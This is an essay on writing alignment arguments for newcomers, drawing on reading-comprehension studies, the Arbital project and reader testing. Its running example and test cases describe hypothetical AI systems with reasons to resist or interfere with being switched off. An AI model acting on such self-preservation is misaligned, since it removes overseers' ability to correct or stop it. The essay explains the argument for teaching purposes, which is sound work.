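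Leaving out a step usually makes an argument harder to follow, because readers still have to make that step themselves. Suppose 40 percent of readers can follow an argument that skips from one claim to another. If the writer fills the gap with three short steps, and 90 percent of the readers who reach each step can follow it, about 73 percent will follow all three. Splitting up a step that nearly everyone can already make helps few readers and takes up everyone's time.

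The step that loses the most readers is usually the best one to work on first. Suppose five steps each have a pass rate of 95 percent and the sixth has a pass rate of 50 percent, so that about 39 percent of readers reach the end. Making one of the easy steps perfect raises that to only 41 percent. Bringing the hard step up to 95 percent raises it to 74 percent.

### What happened when researchers filled the gaps

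Britton and Gülgöz (1991), in *Using Kintsch's Computational Model to Improve Instructional Text*, tested the effect of writing out missing connections. They used the psychologist Walter Kintsch's model of reading to find the places in a 1,000-word history text where readers had to infer something. For example, a text on the Vietnam War might switch from "North Vietnam" to "Hanoi" and leave readers to infer that Hanoi is the capital of North Vietnam. Britton and Gülgöz revised each of these places to make the connection explicit. In an experiment with 170 undergraduates, those who read the revised version recalled much more than those who read the original.

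People can recall sentences without understanding how the ideas fit together, so the researchers also measured that understanding. *Shifting Novices' Mental Representations of Texts Toward Experts'* (Britton and Tidwell, 1991) explains the method. The text came from an Air Force Academy course and described the American bombing of North Vietnam. The researchers chose its 12 most important concepts, such as "Robert McNamara", "military strategy" and "failure", which make 66 pairs. After reading one of the two versions, 83 Air Force recruits rated how closely related the concepts in each pair were. The text's author and seven experts, including an ambassador and three military historians, rated the same pairs.

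The ratings of recruits who had read the original correlated at only about 0.1 with those of the author and experts. The correlation was above 0.5 for recruits who had read the repaired version. The author's and experts' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.8, so the low figure for the original didn't come from confusion among people who knew the subject.

Britton and Tidwell then examined which pairs the recruits got wrong. Some recruits badly misunderstood the roles of McNamara and Maxwell Taylor, two of President Johnson's civilian advisers. Others thought the bombing had been a great success, perhaps because they were in their eleventh day of basic training. To correct such mistakes, the researchers rewrote five of the text's 43 sentences in both the original and the repaired version, then tested both versions on 160 more recruits. The correlations rose to between 0.8 and 0.9.

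Five well-chosen sentences seem to have helped the recruits more than a systematic repair of the whole text. However, the researchers chose them using the same 12 concepts they then tested, so the scores may exaggerate how much better the recruits understood everything else. Rating pairs of concepts is also quite different from following an argument. Still, a model of reading could not have predicted that recruits would take a failed campaign for a success. An alignment writer might be just as surprised by what an aide imagines an AI system to be.

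Later studies suggest that missing causes matter more than other missing connections. *Two Procedures To Improve Instructional Text* (Vidal-Abarca, Martinez and Gilabert, 2000) tested 64 eighth graders to compare Britton and Gülgöz's method with one designed to prompt readers to infer causes. Only the second method helped students learn things they had to infer, and neither had much effect on recall. That conflicts with the large gain in recall that Britton and Gülgöz found, though the sample was small for comparing methods.

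Linderholm, Everson and colleagues (2000) made only repairs of this causal kind in *Effects of causal text revisions on more- and less-skilled readers' comprehension*. They put events in the order they happened, stated people's goals and filled in inadequate explanations. The changes helped both more- and less-skilled readers, but only with a difficult text. An easy passage of a memo probably doesn't need the same treatment as the step from "has a reason to stay on" to "might resist".

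Supplying background separately doesn't replace a clear text. In *The Contribution of Prior Knowledge and Coherent Text to Comprehension*, McKeown, Beck and colleagues (1992) gave students the relevant background before they read a text. Students who read a revised version still recalled more and answered more questions correctly than those who read the original. For a text on the events leading to the American Revolution, Beck and McKeown wrote that the land Britain and France fought over was just west of the 13 colonies, partly to stop students from thinking that the war was about the colonies themselves. A background lesson could cover the same fact, but students would have to remember it at the right moment.

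The result most relevant to alignment writing comes from Voss and Silfies (1996), in *Learning from History Text*. When a history text spelled out causes, how much people learned from it depended on how well they could read. When it didn't, their learning depended on what they already knew. A lawyer or a legislator's aide reads very well and knows little about alignment, so such a reader should do much better with the causes written out. *Designing learnable texts*, a review of studies that used Britton and Gülgöz's method, likewise found that adding missing connections helps most when readers lack knowledge, skill at making inferences or motivation. (Specialists may react differently.)

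These studies used teaching texts, mostly about history. A connection missing from a history text is usually one that everyone would accept once they saw it, but one missing from alignment writing may be a premise the reader rejects. Writing it out can therefore help readers understand the argument while making them believe it less.

### Ways to explain a single step

A writer who has found a skipped step can write it out in several ways. An example is the step from "staying on would help the system reach its goal" to "the system may interfere with the switch".

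A concrete case gives readers something to picture before they meet the general claim. The memo could describe a system that is halfway through a search for customers when it reads an email about switching it off that evening. Readers can see that the system has learned something relevant and might act on it. But one case doesn't establish that the claim holds for nearly any goal, and readers may remember the customers and forget the point. A second case with a very different goal, such as proving theorems, makes what they share clearer.

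Numbers help when a step depends on how large something is. In the paperclip example, comparing 400 with 500 shows how a system could have a reason to stay on and still accept shutdown, which is hard to convey with words like "outweigh". The writer should say that the numbers are invented, or readers may take them for measurements.

Diagrams are useful when a conclusion depends on several premises at once, because prose has to present them one after another. For example, three boxes labeled "does better by staying on", "can affect the switch" and "cares little about instructions" could each have an arrow to a fourth labeled "interferes". A reader can cover one of the three and see that the conclusion no longer follows. But an arrow can mean "causes", "implies" or merely "comes before", so a diagram with unlabeled arrows can hide a skipped step, just as prose can.

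Restating a claim helps readers who misread it the first time, but newcomers can't always tell a restatement from a new claim. Beginning the restatement with "in other words" makes this clear. The technical terms should stay the same in both versions. *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs* (Wolfe and Bowdle, 2024) recommends using unfamiliar terms consistently because that makes it easier for students to connect ideas across sentences.

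Adding "therefore" shows readers which statement is the conclusion, but it doesn't supply a missing reason. The sample sentence already has a "so", and the step is still missing. Adding the word helps the writer more, because the writer has to decide whether the sentences before it support the one after it.

The 2023 post that urged alignment researchers to explain their basics recommends nearly all of these devices. Its advice is to write down the steps they skip in their heads, draw flowcharts even if they look cheesy, explain a concept in several ways, and spell out "A therefore B" even when it seems too obvious to say. It also recommends numbering the meanings of a word that has two in the same text, and continuing until the result verges on self-parody.

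This advice works well for a step that readers often miss. Applying it to every step would make the text very long, and readers couldn't tell the hard parts from the easy ones. The studies of repaired texts suggest being more selective. A writer could begin with a concrete case and a "because" clause, and add a number, a diagram or a restatement only where the step is still difficult.

### Simple versions that lose the argument

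Some writers try to make alignment arguments accessible by shortening them and using easy words. One critic argues that people often do this without considering which information the reader needs. In one short summary, an orangutan uses a stick to control juice while humans control the orangutan, and readers have to decide whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Every word is familiar, but the passage makes little sense to anyone who doesn't already know the argument. The critic instead writes that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and asks whether chimps are better off for it.

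The critic also describes a poster about the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and AGI. The poster gave making a chess AI as an example of what an AGI could do. The critic's partner found this confusing because the poster seemed to define an AGI as an AI that makes chess AIs. The example was accurate, but it distracted from the main difference, which is that an AGI can do many kinds of task.

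These criticisms rest on the critic's own judgment and a few conversations, and nobody seems to have tested whether the new versions work better. But it is easy to do the same damage to the sample sentence:

> Smart AI won't want us to turn it off, so we need to be careful.

A ten-year-old could read this, but it leaves out why the system would want to stay on, that this depends on what else it cares about, and what developers would have to do. It also replaces a claim about what developers can count on with a vague call for care. A writer who checks a simple version against the list of premises can quickly find such losses and decide whether to leave any premise out.

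### Steps hidden in analogies

Analogies can shorten an argument without seeming to leave anything out. One example is the argument that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees. To accept this, a reader has to assume that the AI would have goals of its own and act on them. The two cases also differ because developers have at least some influence over what an AI system wants, while chimps had no say in what humans would want.

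Critics of alignment arguments also use analogies that hide steps. Thorstad writes that his dog would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked, and he suggests that an AI system might likewise prefer to stay on but still shut down on request. He adds that although his dog doesn't always obey him, it won't eat him. But people have bred dogs to live with humans for thousands of years. The analogy works only if developers can make an AI system similarly willing to do as people ask, and the sample sentence is about whether ordinary training does that.

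The examples of the robot with the coffee and the dog with its disgusting snack lead readers to opposite conclusions because they depend on different unstated assumptions about motive, namely that the robot cares only about coffee and that the dog cares about its owner's wishes. A reader who sees only one example may never notice that the writer could have assumed a different motive.

A writer can make the hidden step explicit by completing the sentence "This case is like that one because both ...". For Thorstad's dog, the result might be "An AI system is like a trained dog because both care about what people ask them to do." The aide can now ask whether AI systems do care about this, which is a much better question than whether they are like dogs.

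Readers also need to know the thing an analogy starts from. Wolfe and Bowdle give the example of comparing an atom to a solar system, and warn that an analogy may hinder learning when students don't know the half that is meant to be familiar. Most people know enough about dogs to follow an analogy that starts from them, but far fewer know enough about natural selection to follow a comparison between evolution and the training of neural networks. A writer who uses that comparison has to explain both subjects.

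## Writing one text for newcomers and specialists

The rewritten passage suits the legislator's aide, but it is about eight times as long as the sample sentence, and an alignment researcher would find nothing new in it. At 240 words a minute, the researcher would read the sample sentence in five seconds and the rewrite in about 40. In a post with 20 such passages, a specialist who reads to the end would spend nearly 12 extra minutes.

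Many specialists wouldn't finish a post that has three paragraphs of familiar material before the new result. They may conclude that the post is for somebody else and leave before reaching that result. Some may also feel talked down to, though there is little evidence that plain writing causes this. In the jargon study with 1,192 readers, the plainer text raised readers' opinion of the writer's goodwill, but it didn't explain things they already knew.

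Some psychologists have suggested a less obvious cost, which is that people who know a subject learn less from a text that explains everything.

### Do specialists learn less from explicit texts?

The idea comes largely from *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (McNamara and colleagues, 1996), which reports two experiments on how students understand science texts. In the second, students read one of four versions of a text. The versions differed in how clearly they connected neighboring sentences and how clearly they connected each part to the whole. Students who knew little about the subject did better with a well-connected version, but those who knew more did better with the least connected one, apparently because they had to work out the missing connections themselves.

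This advantage appeared mainly in tasks that required a deeper grasp of the subject, such as solving problems and answering questions that went beyond the text. *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (Editing Research, 2022) reports that all the students recalled more from the well-connected text. The psychologists still concluded that spelling everything out annoys readers and keeps them from thinking the material through for themselves. The article suggests that writers of educational texts might use fewer words like "therefore".

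Later experiments make that look like bad advice for most writers. In 2007 McNamara and Tenaha O'Reilly gave 143 college students a high school text on cell division. Among students who knew the subject, weaker readers did better with the less connected version, but stronger readers did better with the more connected one. The benefit of the less connected version also appeared only in questions about what the text stated, whereas in 1996 it had appeared in questions that went beyond the text. If the effect is real, it is probably narrower than the first study suggested, and it may not apply to alignment researchers, who presumably read well.

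O'Reilly and McNamara later worked on a larger study that found no such effect. McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, randomly assigned 511 high school students to read either more connected or less connected texts on ecosystems or women's suffrage. The average scores on ecosystems were 15.2 out of 33 with the more connected texts and 15.0 with the less connected ones, and on women's suffrage they were 11.2 and 11.4. Students' prior knowledge did not significantly affect which version suited them. One possible reason is that the researchers added and removed connections throughout the texts without checking whether those connections mattered for the test questions.

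Two other studies used readers closer to a research audience and got conflicting results. In one, 65 computing students in Athens who had already studied a topic benefited from a less connected text about it. In the other, technical readers did worse on recall, recognition and problem-solving when researchers removed cues to structure from technical texts.

### Help that gets in the way

Hints, examples and explanations that help beginners can hold back more advanced learners. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The newest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), combined 60 studies with 5,924 participants. More support helped learners with little prior knowledge (d = 0.505) and hurt those who knew more (d = −0.428), according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers.

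If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner who got more support outscored about 69 percent of beginners who got less. The average advanced learner who got less support outscored about 67 percent of advanced learners who got more. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Malamed, in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, adds that helping novices mattered more than withholding help from experts.

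Taken at face value, these figures give a break-even point for a text that everyone has to read in full. If a share f of the readers are newcomers, the average gain from explaining is

0.505f − 0.428(1 − f)

This is positive when f is above about 0.46. In Field's survey, 63 percent of machine learning researchers had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so a text for them should explain it. The formula gives equal weight to gains for newcomers and specialists. It also assumes that readers can't skip anything, which is true in many experiments but not of blog posts. If specialists can easily skip an explanation, it is worth including even when newcomers are a much smaller share of readers.

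The "experts" in these studies may also know far less than the word suggests. *The expertise reversal effect* (2011) reports an experiment in which 104 students, who all said they had no experience with the material, learned about gradient descent. The researchers turned some of them into "experts" by teaching them part of it first. Extra text explaining the animations helped the novices remember and apply what they learned, but it hurt the "experts". Mental effort explained the results better than motivation did, so boredom was probably not the main problem. But a researcher who has known the material for ten years can usually tell at a glance which parts of the extra text are new, which may be hard for a student who learned it minutes ago.

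Most of these participants were also studying settled facts for a test, whereas a specialist reading an alignment post is usually deciding whether to believe what it says. Filling a gap correctly may help a student remember the connection better, but a specialist who fills a gap in a disputed argument may supply a premise the writer never meant, and so judge a different argument. Writers addressing specialists can skip what those readers already know, but they should still state every premise of a new argument.

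### Assuming too much or too little

Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007), in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, tested whether overestimating a reader's knowledge does more damage than underestimating it. They studied 45 pairs, each made up of an expert and a layperson who communicated by typing. The experts were computer science students. The laypeople were students of psychology and the humanities, chosen because they had answered 5 to 8 of 12 questions correctly on each of two tests, one on computers and one on the internet.

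Each layperson sent the expert six prepared questions about the internet and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. The expert's screen showed a rating of the layperson's knowledge on a six-point scale. A third of the experts saw an accurate rating, and the rest saw one that the researchers had raised or lowered by two points. The laypeople answered the six questions themselves before and after the conversation, for up to 18 points.

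| What the rating told the expert | Technical terms the expert used | Layperson's gain in points | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layperson knew more than they did | 19.9 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| The truth | 15.6 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| The layperson knew less than they did | 11.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

Each mistake reduced the layperson's learning by about two points, roughly a quarter of what people learned from well-informed experts. The study is good evidence that both mistakes do harm, and their combined effect is statistically significant (p = 0.03). The measured difference between their effects is tiny, but this is weak evidence that they do equal harm, because with about 15 pairs in each group the true difference could easily be two points in either direction.

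The laypeople's questions didn't make up for the experts' mistakes. Laypeople whose knowledge the expert had overestimated asked roughly three times as many questions about what words and statements meant as the other groups did. When the expert had underestimated their knowledge, laypeople tended to ask for information the expert hadn't given. Yet the experts' answers were just as technical at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, so the questions don't seem to have changed their view of the layperson. A writer, who usually gets no questions, has even less chance of noticing the mistake.

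The experts wrote about 112 words per explanation whatever the rating, so length can't explain why the simpler explanations taught people less. Basic statements took up space that new information could have filled. An article has more room than a chat message, so its writer can cover the basics and then go on to harder material. Underestimating readers should therefore do less harm in an article, as long as they keep reading.

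In *It's Wiser to Assume Too Little Than Too Much*, the psychologist Steven Pinker advises writers to err on the side of explaining. He pictures readers spread along a bell curve, so any level of explanation will bore a few at the top and baffle a few at the bottom. He argues that the curse of knowledge makes writers more likely to overestimate the average reader than to underestimate them. He also warns against confusing clarity with condescension.

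Pinker's claim is compatible with the experiment, because he is talking about which mistake is more likely, and Wittwer and colleagues measured how much harm each one does. If both do similar harm, a writer should correct for the more likely mistake without overcorrecting. If a writer guesses that 60 percent of readers know a term, and writers overestimate by about 10 points, as people did in the trivia experiments, the writer should plan for 50 percent. Planning for 20 percent would underestimate how many readers know the term.

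Experts also sometimes underestimate what laypeople know. Wittwer and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which computer experts underestimated how many laypeople knew common computer terms. Their estimates were especially cautious when the researchers had made the experts' knowledge seem exclusive. In recordings from computer help desks, advisers often explained the same thing several times without noticing that the customer had already understood. An alignment researcher writing for the public may make the same mistake and spend a page explaining what a chatbot is.

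A bell curve may also misdescribe how much readers of alignment writing already know. When a LessWrong post spreads beyond the forum, its readers probably form two clusters, forum regulars and people who have never heard of corrigibility. A text written for the middle could easily be too basic for the regulars and too hard for the newcomers. The writer then has to arrange the text so that the two groups can read different parts of it.

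### Ways to arrange the background

A writer can explain the background in the main text, put it in a section readers can skip, link to it, build it up over a series, or write separate versions for newcomers and specialists.

| Arrangement | Whom it serves best | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation in the running text | Newcomers, and specialists if it is short | Everyone has to read it | Long asides bury the argument |
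| Skippable section | Both groups | The writer has to keep the main text readable without it | Newcomers skip it, or have forgotten it when they need it |
| Links | Specialists | Newcomers have to leave the text | The linked page is a long post with prerequisites of its own |
| Series read in order | Newcomers with time | Months of work, and a long wait for the conclusion | People arrive in the middle |
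| Separate versions | Each group | The writer has to write and update two texts | The versions drift apart, or the simple one loses the argument |

Explaining a term in the running text works best when a clause is enough. A specialist can read "meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down" in about three seconds, and saving that time doesn't justify sending newcomers elsewhere for the definition.

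For an explanation that needs a paragraph or more, a skippable section is usually better. Its label should name what it covers, because "Background" doesn't tell specialists whether they need it. In a text for both the aide and alignment researchers, the argument about shutdown could begin like this:

> Developers can't assume that a capable AI system will be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The next paragraph explains why, and readers who know the argument from instrumental convergence can skip it.

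Specialists get the claim in one sentence and can skip the explanation to reach what is new. The explanation comes where newcomers need it, so they don't have to remember it from an opening section. An opening section wasn't enough for the students in McKeown and Beck's experiment. The arrangement fails if the main text later relies on something that appears only in the skipped paragraph, such as a qualification that specialists wouldn't guess. A writer can check for this by reading the draft without that paragraph.

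Adding a link takes almost no effort, which may be why forum writers use so many. But if a post links to three prerequisites and each of those links to three more, a newcomer who follows them all has 12 extra posts to read, which takes two hours at ten minutes each. Newcomers also have to choose a reading order, which they aren't well placed to do. In one experiment on linked texts, readers who knew little about the subject learned more when they chose each section for its connection to the last one than when they chose whatever interested them most. Readers with intermediate knowledge learned equally well either way. If a link is necessary, the writer can put the one sentence the argument needs in the text and use the link for the rest.

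A series can introduce ideas in the order they build on each other, and it can cover more of them than would fit in one post. But people find posts through searches and shared links, so many will start partway through. If each part opens with a two-sentence summary of the earlier conclusions it relies on, these readers can decide whether to go back.

Separate versions make most sense when the two groups want different things. A legislative aide may want to know what a law could require, while a machine learning researcher may want to see the experiments. If both want the same argument and differ only in vocabulary, a few added clauses could serve both with much less work than a second version.

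### Arbital's attempt to fit the path to the reader

In 2014, Yudkowsky proposed avoiding these compromises with Arbital, a website that would guide each reader through a subject based on what they already knew. Alexei Andreev, who started building it with him in 2015, tells the story in *Arbital postmortem* (2018).

Writers on Arbital declared what each page required and what it taught. In Arbital's example, a page on multiplication requires a page on addition. Arbital instructed writers to add a requirement only when they were pretty sure the reader wouldn't understand the page without it. For each user, the site recorded each prerequisite as "known", "not known" (the default) or "wanted", and it used questionnaires to find out what people wanted to learn.

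Software can use this information to build a route. It collects everything a page requires and everything those pages require in turn, leaves out what the reader already knows, and sorts the rest so that every page comes after its prerequisites. For the sample sentence, a machine learning engineer might get two pages, on instrumental convergence and corrigibility, and the aide might get four. This is close to a working model of inferential distance, but the site marked a prerequisite as known once a user had gone through the page that taught it. People can go through an explanation without understanding it, like the man who had been through explanations of Bayes's theorem and still couldn't work out the probability of a banana.

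Arbital could also hold several versions of a page, called lenses. One page was titled "Arithmetical hierarchy: If you don't read logic", and the site had labels for high-speed and low-speed explanations.

The project attracted too few writers for anyone to find out how well this worked. The team had switched its main subject from AI safety to mathematics, partly to win a wider audience. People said they would love a site with intuitive explanations of mathematics, but Andreev eventually realized that they wanted to read the explanations and that few would write one. At its height the site had about a dozen regular contributors and about 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from links to Yudkowsky's old introduction to Bayes's theorem. The team spent months adjusting the system of prerequisites on about 30 pages. They later turned the site toward debate and then blogging, and Andreev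 gave up at the end of 2017.

Andreev writes that modular explanations are very hard to write, especially if they have to form a coherent sequence. Qiaochu Yuan, whom the team had invited to contribute, explained in a comment why he never did. He didn't want his explanations to depend on other people's pages that he hadn't checked, or to have to fit someone else's way of presenting the subject. If he wrote the whole sequence himself, he would have to keep track of everything the reader had learned so far, and he couldn't picture his audience. He found it much easier to answer questions on a mathematics forum, where he could see what one person was confused about and got thanked for helping.

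Yuan's reasons apply to anyone writing for several kinds of reader. Each optional section doubles the number of paths through the text. With three optional sections there are eight paths, and the next paragraph has to make sense after any of them.

We can't tell from Arbital's failure whether tailored routes help readers. Many people loved its best-known product, a new guide to Bayes's rule by Yudkowsky, but Andreev says it wasn't obvious whether they loved the format or just the writing. He also blames other things for the failure, including the number of features and the team's reluctance to look for users early.

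In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved Arbital's public content to LessWrong. The announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), says that Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words. Lenses remain as tabs at the top of a page, and anyone can add one. The team presents them mainly as a way to write an alternative to someone's page without overwriting it, though a user pointed out that they had also been meant for different audiences. Several users found the word "lens" confusing, and one suggested "version". Old pages still show their prerequisites and routes, but writers can't use those features for new pages.

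The imported articles had no set reading order. According to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the team picked about twenty and ordered them based on its own taste and feedback from paid test readers. The original site was meant to give every reader a different route, but its pages now come with a single recommended one, which one editor can maintain.

### A short book with a long supplement

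Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, used a simpler arrangement for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The chapters rely heavily on parables and analogies, and each ends with a link to online pages that answer common questions and discuss the harder points at greater length. Newcomers can ignore the links, while skeptics can use them to look up particular objections.

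Reviewers disagreed about how clear the book is. The Guardian's reviewer found it clear, even in the passages on how developers train AI models. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, found some of its examples confusing and important premises underexplained. In particular, she thought the argument relied on a very rapid jump in AI's abilities, which the book did little to defend. A MIRI researcher replied that the argument doesn't need such a jump. If that is right, it made sense to spare newcomers the topic. But readers who knew the older arguments expected to find it, and a sentence saying that the argument didn't need the jump might have kept them from thinking that a premise was missing.

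Reviewers and other readers who judge the argument by the printed pages won't get much from the supplement. The main text therefore needs at least a sentence on anything a fair-minded specialist would consider a serious gap.

After the book came out, a similar omission in an essay for general readers led to a dispute on LessWrong. The essay compared AI systems to shapes that all pass the same test, to show that developers can't tell from good test results which system they have. One critic objected that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so training doesn't pick among the shapes at random. The essay's author knew of the objection but hadn't had time to cover it, and thought the tendency was too weak to remove the problem. Someone at MIRI added that refining arguments for experts takes time away from warning policymakers and the public.

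The critic had no objection to writing for newcomers, and had given copies of the book to two mathematics professors, but didn't accept that a young or general audience was a reason to leave out the concept of simplicity. The critic suggested explaining it with a box behind a tree. If part of a box is visible on each side of the trunk, most people assume they are seeing one box, although two shorter boxes would look the same from the front. This example takes two sentences and no technical terms, so it could have gone in the essay itself, where both newcomers and specialists would have read it.

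## Testing a draft on readers

A writer can check whether the example of the box behind a tree explains simplicity to a newcomer by showing it to one and seeing what they make of it. This is a reader test, in which the writer watches or questions real readers to find where a draft doesn't work for them. It gives the writer information about readers that people lack when they misjudge what others know.

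### How little feedback writers need

In 1992 the psychologists Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher published experiments in which college students wrote descriptions of geometric figures. Other students used each description to pick the right figure out of a set of similar ones. Only half of the writers learned how well their readers had done. *The Role of Readers in Writing Development* (Rijlaarsdam, Braaksma and colleagues, 2009), a review of such studies, reports that the writers who got feedback improved their descriptions when they revised them and the others didn't. The feedback also helped writers describe new figures.

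It is surprising that this worked, because a score shows a writer that a description failed but not why. Traxler and Gernsbacher followed up in 1993 with three experiments in which half of the writers did the readers' task before revising. Those writers improved their descriptions, while writers who did a different task didn't. The third experiment showed that borrowing good ideas from the descriptions they read couldn't explain the improvement.

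Holliway (2002), in *Perspective-taking in Young Writer’s Descriptive Writing*, adapted the experiment for 154 fifth and ninth graders. Each student described three tangrams (figures made of simple flat shapes). A week later, they all learned which of their descriptions had led a reader to the right figure. One group then revised right away. Another first rated another student's descriptions, and a third first used another student's descriptions to pick out figures, as the readers had. In the last session, everyone described three new figures. The table gives the average number of figures, out of three, that readers identified correctly across both grades.

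| What the writers did | First descriptions | Revised descriptions | New figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got feedback only | 1.95 | 2.28 | 1.93 |
| Got feedback and rated another student's descriptions | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.34 |
| Got feedback and did the reader's task | 1.67 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

Only the students who did the reader's task improved significantly, and Holliway credits the improvement to taking the reader's place. But those students also started lowest, and a group that starts low by chance will usually score higher next time whatever it does. On the new figures, they scored barely higher than the students who had rated descriptions. The experiment is decent evidence that writers benefit from working with someone else's attempt at the same task, but weaker evidence about which kind of work is best. The students who got only feedback finished at the level where they had started, so the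 lasting benefit that Traxler and Gernsbacher found among college students may not extend to younger writers.

Writers seem to benefit less from being told to think about the reader than from seeing how readers respond. Rijlaarsdam and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Sato and Matsushima in which ninth graders wrote descriptions of figures for seventh graders to draw. The texts improved when the writers saw what the readers had drawn and said, but not when they were told to keep their audience in mind. The benefit of seeing the readers' responses carried over to later texts.

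Feedback doesn't always teach people to judge an audience, though. In *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, Nedergaard and Smith (2024) had pairs take turns giving one-word clues to a hidden word. "Love" is the clue that comes to mind for "heart", but "cardiovascular" is much more likely to make a partner guess it. In the first of their three experiments, players saw after every turn whether the clue had worked, but they didn't seem to get better at taking their partner's perspective. One possible reason is that every word needs a different clue, whereas a lesson about describing one figure, such as mentioning which way the triangle points, applies to the next. Arguments are probably somewhere in between. A writer may learn from one test to give reasons as well as names, but will still have to test the next draft to find out which reasons are missing.

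A writer testing an argument about AI and shutdown also has to invent a measure of success, whereas a description of a figure can be judged simply by whether the reader picks the right figure.

### Learning from transcripts of confused readers

At Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, Karen Schriver noticed that writers who had spent years watching people struggle with documents seemed much better at planning a text than writers with years of editing experience. Schriver's *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?* (1994) describes an attempt to teach this skill to 117 students from ten professional writing classes.

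Five of the classes worked through ten lessons, each built around a badly written guide to some part of the university's computer system. The students marked the places where they expected a beginner to have trouble and wrote a sentence describing each problem. Then they read a transcript of a real beginner thinking aloud while reading the same guide, and marked the problems they had missed. Their teachers gave them no feedback. The other five classes learned about audiences in more usual ways, such as role playing and criticizing each other's papers.

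In one transcript, a person reads a manual for a text editor called EMACS. The manual mentions commands to "fill text", and the reader guesses that this means putting data from one text into another. It actually means adjusting the line breaks so that the lines are about the same length. The manual then refers to another section for an explanation, but the reader decides not to look it up for lack of time. Anyone who relies on links to explain their terms should expect some readers to skip the links.

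Before and after the lessons, students in all ten classes tried to predict what would confuse a first-year student in short science articles from *Time* and *Newsweek*. Schriver identified the real problems by having 30 first-year students think aloud as they read each article. A problem counted if at least three of them had trouble at the same place. The average number of correct predictions rose from 3.25 to 5.25 in the classes that had studied the transcripts. In the other classes it fell from 3.04 to 2.46, which could be due to chance.

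After training, students marked about 7.4 problems per article, up from 4.7. A student could get a high score by marking every sentence as confusing, so Schriver also compared how often students marked passages that confused people (hits) with how often they marked passages that didn't (false alarms). The trained students had become significantly better at telling confusing passages from clear ones.

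The most useful result for alignment writers is that students noticed far more omissions after the lessons. Before the lessons, they mostly complained about what was on the page, and noticed fewer than one problem per article caused by something missing, such as a definition, an example or a link between ideas. Afterwards the trained students noticed nearly four, while their complaints about what was on the page hardly changed. (These figures are estimates from a sample of 400 of the students' comments.) A skipped step is an omission of this kind, which writers find hardest to see in their own work.

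The study has weaknesses. Students marked and described readers' problems in both the lessons and the final test, so some of the gain may come from practice at the task. The five trained classes had at least 12 students each, or at least 60 in total, but the results cover only 43. If the keener students were more likely to stay, the lessons would look more effective than they were. The study also measured how well students predicted problems, not whether they could fix them. But the students trained on computer manuals and got better at predicting problems in science articles, so they had learned something more general than what beginners find hard about computers.

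A writer who watches readers may also need to work out what went wrong. Rijlaarsdam and colleagues describe an experiment in which six-year-olds watched one doll describe an object and another try to identify it. Children who judged whether each doll had done its job later did very well at both jobs without having practised either, while children who only watched gained much less. Patchan and Schunn (2015) cite a study in which students who only read their classmates' papers later wrote worse papers than students who also rated and commented on them. A writer should therefore write down a diagnosis for each problem a reader has, as Schriver's students did, even when the diagnosis seems obvious.

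### Running a test

The test reader should match the profile the writer has already drawn up. For the memo on shutdown, that means a legislator's aide or, if none is available, someone with a similar education who has never read about alignment. A colleague is easier to find but will fill in gaps in the explanation without noticing them.

The writer asks the aide to read the memo as she would at work, and to say aloud whatever goes through her mind after each sentence or so. It helps to tell her that the writer is testing the draft, not her. If she goes quiet, the writer can ask what she is thinking. "Does that make sense?" is a worse prompt because it invites her to say yes. The writer notes what she says and where in the text she says it, including wrong guesses that she makes in passing and then forgets. The reader who made the guess about "fill text", for example, expected to find out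 soon what the phrase meant, and might never have mentioned the guess afterwards.

When meeting isn't possible, the writer can send the draft and ask the reader to mark every place where they slowed down, reread a sentence or had to guess. This takes less time, but the marks show only where the reader had trouble, so the writer has to work out why.

Thinking aloud mostly catches problems that readers notice. Patchan and Schunn point out that people reading to understand a text pay no attention to its faults unless those faults hinder understanding. If the aide takes "agent" to mean a representative and the sentence still seems to make sense, she will read on and have nothing to report. The test therefore needs two more parts.

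After she finishes reading, the writer takes the memo away and asks her to explain its argument as she would to a coworker who hasn't read it, without using any of its technical terms. This keeps her from repeating the memo's phrases, which can maintain the double illusion of transparency. The writer can then compare her explanation with the list of premises. If she leaves one out, she may only have thought it too obvious to mention, so it helps to ask her "And why would it do that?" before concluding that she missed it. If she adds a claim the memo doesn't make, that is a clearer sign of misunderstanding.

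The writer then asks her to apply the argument to new cases, preferably one where it holds and one where it doesn't. Suppose a publisher has an AI system that plans its own work and is halfway through translating a novel when the staff announce that they will switch it off tonight. A reader who has understood the memo will say that the system has a reason to avoid this, and that whether it tries depends on how much weight it gives to following instructions. Now suppose the publisher also has a spam filter that sorts each email as it arrives and makes no plans. The memo gives no reason to expect the filter to resist being switched off. A reader who thinks it would resist has mistaken a claim about systems that plan for a claim about all software. These questions test an argument by having the reader use it, just as asking a reader to pick out a figure tests a description. Holliway likewise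 suggests that classmates may give each other more useful feedback when they have to use a text than when they only comment on it.

For most writers, the hardest rule to follow is to explain nothing until the test is over. Once the writer has told the aide what "corrigible" means, the aide's later answers depend on the conversation as well as the memo, and future readers will have only the memo. The explanation the writer held back is often the sentence the draft needs, so it is worth writing down immediately.

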